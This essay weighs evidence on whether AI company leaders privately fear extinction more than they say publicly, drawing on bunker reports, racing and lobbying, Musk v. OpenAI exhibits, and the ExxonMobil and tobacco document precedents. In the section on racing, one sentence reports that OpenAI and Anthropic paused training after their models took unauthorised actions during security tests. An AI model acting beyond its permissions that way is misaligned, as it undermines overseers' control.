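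We can't infer much from the price either. Fortune (2024) put the cost at over $270 million, and *Mark Zuckerberg is joining Jeff Bezos in Miami’s billionaire bunker* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) later put it at $300 million, but both figures are for the whole estate. If a shelter alone cost $100 million and its owner had $100 billion, he would be spending 0.1% of his fortune, the equivalent of $200 for a family with $200,000. If he would give up everything he owns to stay alive, the shelter is worth buying if it improves his chance of survival by at least one in a thousand. A 1% chance of a war, plague or other disaster, with a one-in-ten chance that the shelter saves him, is enough to justify buying it, even if he has never thought about AI.

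Human extinction is a poor reason to build a shelter, as Altman pointed out. A shelter might help its owner survive a pandemic or the riots after a power grid collapse, either of which AI could conceivably cause, but it wouldn't protect against something able to kill everyone. In 2016, Zuckerberg, who has the best-documented shelter of the three, called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

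Rich people were buying refuges long before chatbots became popular. In 2017, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had one. A luxury bunker company told Business Insider that it had sold 200 of its 232 high-end models in the five years up to 2021. *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza, 2024) reported that ordinary buyers were driving up sales by late 2024, mainly because they feared nuclear war. If half of the billionaires who don't fear AI have a refuge and 60% of those who do fear it have one, then owning a refuge is only weak evidence of that fear, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

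Harris nevertheless cited bunkers in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) published in April. "Right now the AI company leaders are building bunkers," he said, adding that many wealthy people were too. He named no leader and gave no source, so he may have been repeating press reports about people like Zuckerberg. He was also promoting a film about AI and a campaign whose slogan was "don't build bunkers, write laws", so here too he had an interest in making the claim.

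The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones told a more specific story on CNBC in May 2025. He had attended a technology conference with some 40 guests about two weeks earlier, according to Ground News' *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division*. The conference followed Chatham House rules, which let guests repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Jones said that when someone asked a panel of four AI developers what they were doing about security, they answered that competition left them unable to stop. One of them then said he was buying 100 acres in the Midwest, with cattle, chickens and provisions. In the version Jay transcribed in *Big Tech Sees the Fire but Won’t Name the Arsonist*, the developer also thought the world would not take the threat seriously until an accident killed 50 to 100 million people.

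Jones gave his own name, heard the remark himself and repeated it within weeks, so his report is stronger evidence than Bartlett's stories about friends. The conference had debated whether AI had a 10% chance of killing half of humanity within 20 years, and a farm could help the survivors of such a disaster. Of the stories about refuges, this is the best evidence that somebody is preparing for a disaster caused by AI. But Jones called the four men developers, not chief executives, and 100 acres would cost only about a million dollars at $10,000 an acre. The remark could also have been partly a joke, though Jones took it seriously.

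The 10% figure became more impressive as Jones repeated the story. On CNBC he said that the "vast majority of the room" had disagreed with the proposition, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Chance AI Kills Off 50% Of Humanity Within Next 20 Years*. Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs* reported him as saying that all four developers argued for it, and noted that he was vague about their reasons. A month later, Jones (2025), in *I've Spent My Life Measuring Risk*, repeated that four top developers had agreed, but left out both the disagreement in the room and the farm. By then he was using the story to argue against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

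Jay changed the meaning further. The developer had predicted that the world wouldn't react until millions died, and Jay concluded that the technology companies would wait for those deaths before acting. The original remark resembles the one about Chernobyl that Russell attributes to a chief executive. If the two speakers are different people, the developer's remark independently supports the claim that some insiders expect governments to act only after a disaster. Nobody can check this, because both speakers are anonymous.

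### Racing

AI leaders can believe their own warnings and still build AI, though critics often argue that anyone who really believed them would stop. Stopping makes sense only if it lowers the risk. Imagine a chief executive who puts the chance of human extinction this century at 20% if a rival leads the race and 18% if her own company does. She will race, because by her own estimate, dropping out makes extinction more likely. A chief executive who puts the chance at 0.1% whoever leads will also race, for the money or the science. Since both race, we can't tell from their racing which of them holds which view.

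Insiders describe reasoning much like hers. Nolan reported Coxon's view that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they expect no rival to be as responsible. Harris told his April interviewer that people at the top of the industry have a kind of "death wish". He meant that they take the risk because they think the technology is inevitable and trust themselves more than others.

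If five chief executives each believe that their own company is the safest one to lead AI development, at least four are wrong. The belief is also suspiciously convenient, because it lets them do what they already want to do out of ambition, though it can still be sincere. Their racing is evidence that they are confident in themselves or want to win, and either is compatible with fearing AI's risks.

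Offering executives an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be a better test of their private views. Suppose the agreement cut the frightened executive's estimate from 18% to 10%. She would have a strong reason to accept, while the unworried one would lose revenue for a reduction of at most 0.1 percentage points. But a company might also accept for competitive reasons, either to preserve its lead or to gain time to catch up.

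The leaders have started to talk about such an offer. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reported that Altman had suggested the leading companies were discussing collective action, and noted that Amodei's proposed limits depended on industry-wide coordination. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favored binding rules as well as voluntary slowing, according to Nolan. A frightened executive would be more likely to make these statements than an unworried one, but they remain fairly weak evidence until somebody signs an agreement that requires a sacrifice.

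The companies' conduct that summer was mixed. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Pausing costs money, but fear of lawsuits could explain it just as well as fear of extinction. But on 28 August, two weeks before Altman agreed on the need to pace development, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

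### Lobbying

Lobbying seems to reveal more about leaders' views than racing does, because a company can support rules that bind everyone without falling behind its rivals. A leader who privately wants governments to step in should at least not fight them when they try. Yet Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Obsolete Newsletter described the bill as the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States.

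The companies divided more clearly over its milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In March 2025, Google and OpenAI had both asked the White House for federal rules that would override state laws on the most capable models.

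Political spending followed a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up its own committees that summer and autumn. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

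Meta's conduct matches Zuckerberg's public dismissals of extinction risk, and Anthropic's matches Amodei's warnings. Conduct and public statements differ more at OpenAI and Google, since Altman and Demis Hassabis both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But Hassabis ran a laboratory inside Google and may not have decided what the parent company lobbied for.

Opposition to one bill is weak evidence of a leader's risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% may think that a particular bill wouldn't reduce it, or that fifty sets of state rules would be worse than one federal law, while someone who puts it at 0.1% may just want to avoid the paperwork. Support can be weak evidence too. Anthropic already published a safety framework of the kind that SB 53 requires, so it had to change little to comply. If a company opposed every binding proposal, state and federal, strict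 and mild, and offered no alternative, that would be much better evidence, though mainly against its leader's claim to want regulation. Russell's unnamed executive made that claim, but nobody can look up what his company lobbied for without knowing who he is.

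## What documents show, and which ones could decide the matter

Lobbying records show what a company asked for, though its chief executive may have wanted something else. Contemporaneous documents, such as emails, minutes, journal entries or recordings made at the time of the events, can come closer to what the executive thought. Each has a date, an author, a recipient and exact wording, so a reader can compare it with what the same person was telling the public that month.

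### John Dean and the tapes

People can rarely check a retold conversation against a recording, but they could after Watergate. In June 1973 John Dean, formerly President Nixon's counsel, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings, several of them about hiding the White House's part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. Soon afterwards the committee learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared Dean's testimony about two meetings with transcripts of the tapes.

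Dean remembered the first meeting, on 15 September 1972, badly. He testified that Nixon opened by praising his work and welcoming the fact that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, a minor figure. He also said he had warned Nixon that the cover-up might unravel. In the transcript, Nixon does not open with either remark, and Dean later predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did eventually compliment him on "putting your fingers in the leaks", a striking phrase that Dean forgot. Neisser concluded that Dean was remembering the meeting as he felt it should have gone.

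Dean did much better on the first hour of the second meeting, on 21 March 1973, when he mostly delivered a prepared report. He correctly recalled warning of a "cancer" on the presidency, but added a line about it killing the president that he hadn't spoken. Nixon said several times that day that a million dollars in hush money would be no problem. Dean remembered the remark but placed it on 13 March, and told the senators he could "very vividly" recall Nixon rolling back his chair to say it.

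Yet Dean was right on the main points, that Nixon knew about the cover-up and was willing to pay for silence. Neisser called such memories "repisodic", meaning that they feel like the memory of one event but preserve what many events had in common. Stuart Russell's claim that leading chief executives say "I wish I could stop" could be true in this way, even if none of them used those words. But Dean had met Nixon often. A guest who hears a founder talk at only one dinner has no series of conversations to draw a theme from, and his account may be no more accurate than Dean's account of the 15 September meeting.

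A listener who remembers only the gist of a private conversation may well recall that a leader wanted to slow down, but not whether the leader put the chance of extinction at 10% or 25%. The gist is therefore not enough to support the claim that leaders' private estimates are higher than their public ones, which depends on such numbers.

Hard questioning didn't make Dean's testimony much more accurate. When Senator Howard Baker pressed him for Nixon's exact words, Dean first admitted that he couldn't recall them, then supplied some that weren't on the tape. Neisser thought the exchange may have made Dean more believable overall. He also guessed that Dean's ambition had made his memory worse than most people's. In any case, one witness isn't enough to show how common such errors are.

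### The Musk v. OpenAI files

The largest release of AI leaders' private papers so far came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported 11 days of testimony, more than 20 witnesses and hundreds of exhibits. The most relevant exhibits date from 2015 to 2018, when Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were setting up OpenAI and then quarrelling over who should control it.

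Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* quotes a November 2015 email to Altman in which Musk called AI "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and wrote that "action should follow belief". A month later the two men drafted the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, which mentioned no threat. Musk explained that the "whole point" of the release was to attract talent. He had already stated his fear publicly, telling an audience at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, in nearly the same words as the email. Anyone who compared only the email and the opening of the announcement would wrongly think he was hiding it.

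Altman was, if anything, calmer in his 2015 emails than in his public warning that February about superhuman machine intelligence. In May he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not", so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In June he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", and in October a safety board that would hold a "second key" to anything dangerous. The May email is good evidence that one future leader felt unable to stop AI a decade before Russell's anonymous executive said much the same, but it doesn't show that Altman wanted to stop it.

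The documents reveal a private motive that the public didn't hear. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk that making AI open source was "actually very dangerous", according to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*. This fits his public position, as he had signed an open letter on AI safety research a year earlier. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". In March, Brockman gave a different reason in draft answers for a Wired fact checker: sharing research was best for the world in the short term, though OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology. The gap between the private and public accounts is therefore about why OpenAI shared its work, not how likely its founders thought a catastrophe was.

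In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and that the company structure Musk wanted would let him become a dictator too. In its public charter, published the following April, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The public therefore learned that OpenAI was worried about concentrated power, but not that its founders feared Hassabis and each other.

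The closest thing to a risk estimate in these exhibits came from Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk. In February 2018 she texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. She gave no number or period, didn't say what a bad future would be, and didn't run an AI company. Musk did give a number that December, 0% ("Not 1%"), but it was for the chance that OpenAI would stay relevant to the race with Google without drastic changes.

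Brockman's journal is the most private of these documents and comes closest to recording a hidden view. On 6 November 2017 he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Afterwards Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit if they changed course three months later, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported, more harshly, that he had called the nonprofit mission "a lie". Brockman testified that he had never meant the world to see these "very deeply personal writings", as TechCentral.ie reported. The journal lets us compare what he told Musk with what he wrote for himself about the same subject at almost the same time. But that subject was OpenAI's structure. In another entry he asked what would take him to a billion dollars, and none of the published entries discusses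 whether AI might kill everyone.

Brockman testified that when Musk left in February 2018, Musk told staff he would develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety, because it was pointless for the sheep to worry about safety if the wolves didn't. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk called one young researcher, who had warned against racing, a "jackass" at an all-hands meeting. In March 2018 Musk told a festival audience in Texas that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. If Brockman's account is accurate, this is the best example in the case of a leader who sounded more careless among colleagues than on stage. But Brockman was a defendant recalling a speech from eight years earlier. Like Musk's testimony about Larry Page, his is a retold conversation, though given under oath.

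Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the argument about AI risk out of the trial. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to The Durango Herald. She also barred Russell from using the word "extinction" in front of the jury because it would be prejudicial. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested that "we all could die because of AI", she replied that plenty of people might not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, didn't dispute the danger. He implied that Musk's worries grew whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

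On 18 May the advisory jury found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission, let alone whether they had been honest about extinction. Neither side's lawyers had much reason to look for private risk estimates, so the lack of one in the exhibits is only weak evidence that none exists.

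### How researchers proved a gap at ExxonMobil

Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 of the oil company's documents and found that its public statements differed from its internal ones. Of the internal documents that took a position, 80% acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the company's "advertorials", paid advertisements in the New York Times written like opinion pieces, did so, and 81% expressed doubt.

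Much of this contrast could have come from changes in the science, since most of the internal documents were older than the advertisements. The researchers therefore didn't count doubts that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about its human cause in documents from 1995 or earlier. They found the same pattern when they compared only overlapping years. Both researchers also independently classified a random sample of 36 documents, and their overall ratings agreed for 89% of them.

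ExxonMobil objected that Supran and Oreskes had read less than 3% of the available advertorials and had failed to distinguish clearly between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. Supran and Oreskes answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that most of the advertorials weren't about climate change. They then examined 1,448 advertisements and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. ExxonMobil's objection was reasonable, and examining a larger sample was the right way to answer it.

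In 2023 the same two researchers, Supran and Oreskes, joined the climate scientist Rahmstorf to test the company's numbers in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They examined 16 projections that its scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that 63% to 83% were accurate, depending on how one counts and measures them. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent models. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions".

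The tobacco files are a similar case on a larger scale. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 its chief executive and six others told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. One lawyer's memo can't show what a different man believed 31 years later. But lawsuits and the settlements of 1998 made millions of pages public, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

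These comparisons are convincing because the private and public statements were about the same question, and there were enough of them that one odd memo couldn't explain the difference. Comparing AI leaders' statements would be harder in one way, because the oil and tobacco companies reassured the public, whereas several AI leaders already give frightening public estimates. A researcher would have to show that their private estimates were even higher. But the comparison would also be easier in that nobody would need to know the true risk of extinction, since a leader who believes it is 40% and says 10% is misleading people even if it is really 2%.

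### The documents that could come next

Suppose a chief executive emailed a co-founder in March that he put the chance of human extinction by 2036 at 40%, and in April told an interviewer it was 10%. This would be strong evidence of a gap between his private and public views if the email was authentic, both figures covered the same outcome and period, and neither was conditional on something the other wasn't, such as a slowdown. The evidence would be stronger if he was deciding how much to spend on safety when he wrote the email, because he would then have had a reason to give the co-founder his real estimate. Other emails from the same months would show whether the 40% was his settled view or reflected a passing mood. No document published so far comes close to meeting these conditions.

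The US Federal Trade Commission may already have some relevant documents. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A deception case involves comparing what a company told customers with the facts, so investigators have a reason to compare internal statements with public ones. An internal assessment that rated a model as much more dangerous than the published one did would be evidence of a gap between the two,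 and a series of matching assessments would be evidence against one. But the commission is asking about incidents and safeguards, not extinction, and it generally keeps subpoenaed material confidential unless it brings a case.

Share-sale filings are certain to become public if the sales go ahead. A company can submit its first draft to American regulators confidentially, but it must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors. The filing has to list the main risks to the investment, and executives face legal liability for misleading statements in it. Lawyers therefore include even remote dangers to protect the company, so a warning about human extinction would be weaker evidence of leaders' views than it sounds. If the warning matched the board's own assessment, it would count against a gap between leaders' public and private views. Evidence for a gap would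 be a filing that mentioned only lawsuits and competition when the board had discussed a serious chance of catastrophe. OpenAI gave investors an odd warning of this kind in its 2018 term sheet, advising them to think of their money as a donation, partly because nobody knew "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

Board papers would be more useful than filings, because directors need to know about dangers to do their job. If minutes showed a chief executive arguing that a model might escape human control in the same month that he was reassuring reporters, that would be evidence of a gap between his private and public views. Minutes in which he gave directors the same warning as the public would be evidence against one. The best evidence that leaders feel unable to stop would be a proposal for a joint slowdown that rivals had turned down. It would be hard to argue that a leader felt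 this way if they had privately rejected such an offer. But minutes record what an executive told the board, which may not be what he believed. Ortutay reported that two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

An internal survey could provide actual numbers if it defined the outcome and the period. If it was anonymous, respondents would also have little reason to please anyone. Suppose a company's ten most senior executives gave a median estimate of 30% for extinction by 2036, while the median public estimate from those who had given one was 10%. That would support a gap between private and public views, and two medians of about 10% would count against it. A survey of researchers alone wouldn't show what their leaders think.

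Whistleblowers could supply any of these documents. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and federal law protects people who report securities violations. A disclosure that included a leader's dated messages would be much better evidence than Jacob Coxon's general description of executives who sound calmer in the press than in private. If the messages matched the leader's interviews, they would be evidence against such a gap, though an employee who found only matching statements would have little reason to disclose them.

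### Why a released document can still mislead

That last problem affects court exhibits too, because each side picks the documents that help it. OpenAI published some of the founders' emails on its website during the case. The judge admitted Brockman's journal, but the jury couldn't see texts in which Musk discussed a settlement and then threatened to make Brockman and Altman the most hated men in America. Readers of trial exhibits usually can't test their conclusions on a larger sample, as the ExxonMobil researchers could.

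Lawyers also withhold documents under legal privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice. An executive's frankest account of a danger may well be in a memo to the company's lawyers. Courts can lift the privilege if a client used the advice to commit a fraud, as a Minnesota judge did for tens of thousands of tobacco documents. But they normally need evidence of the fraud from another source.

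What Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, is also weak evidence of what he thinks now that the company sells AI to more than a billion people. Newer emails may be less candid, because every leader in the industry has now seen colleagues' private messages read out in court. Some leaders may have been careful long before that. In July 2018 Zilis told Musk of a rumor, which she had heard from Altman and another friend, that part of Hassabis's inner group met in a London coffee shop without their phones so that Hassabis couldn't spy on them. Her email is good evidence that the rumor was going around, but as a secondhand report it doesn't show that the meetings took place.
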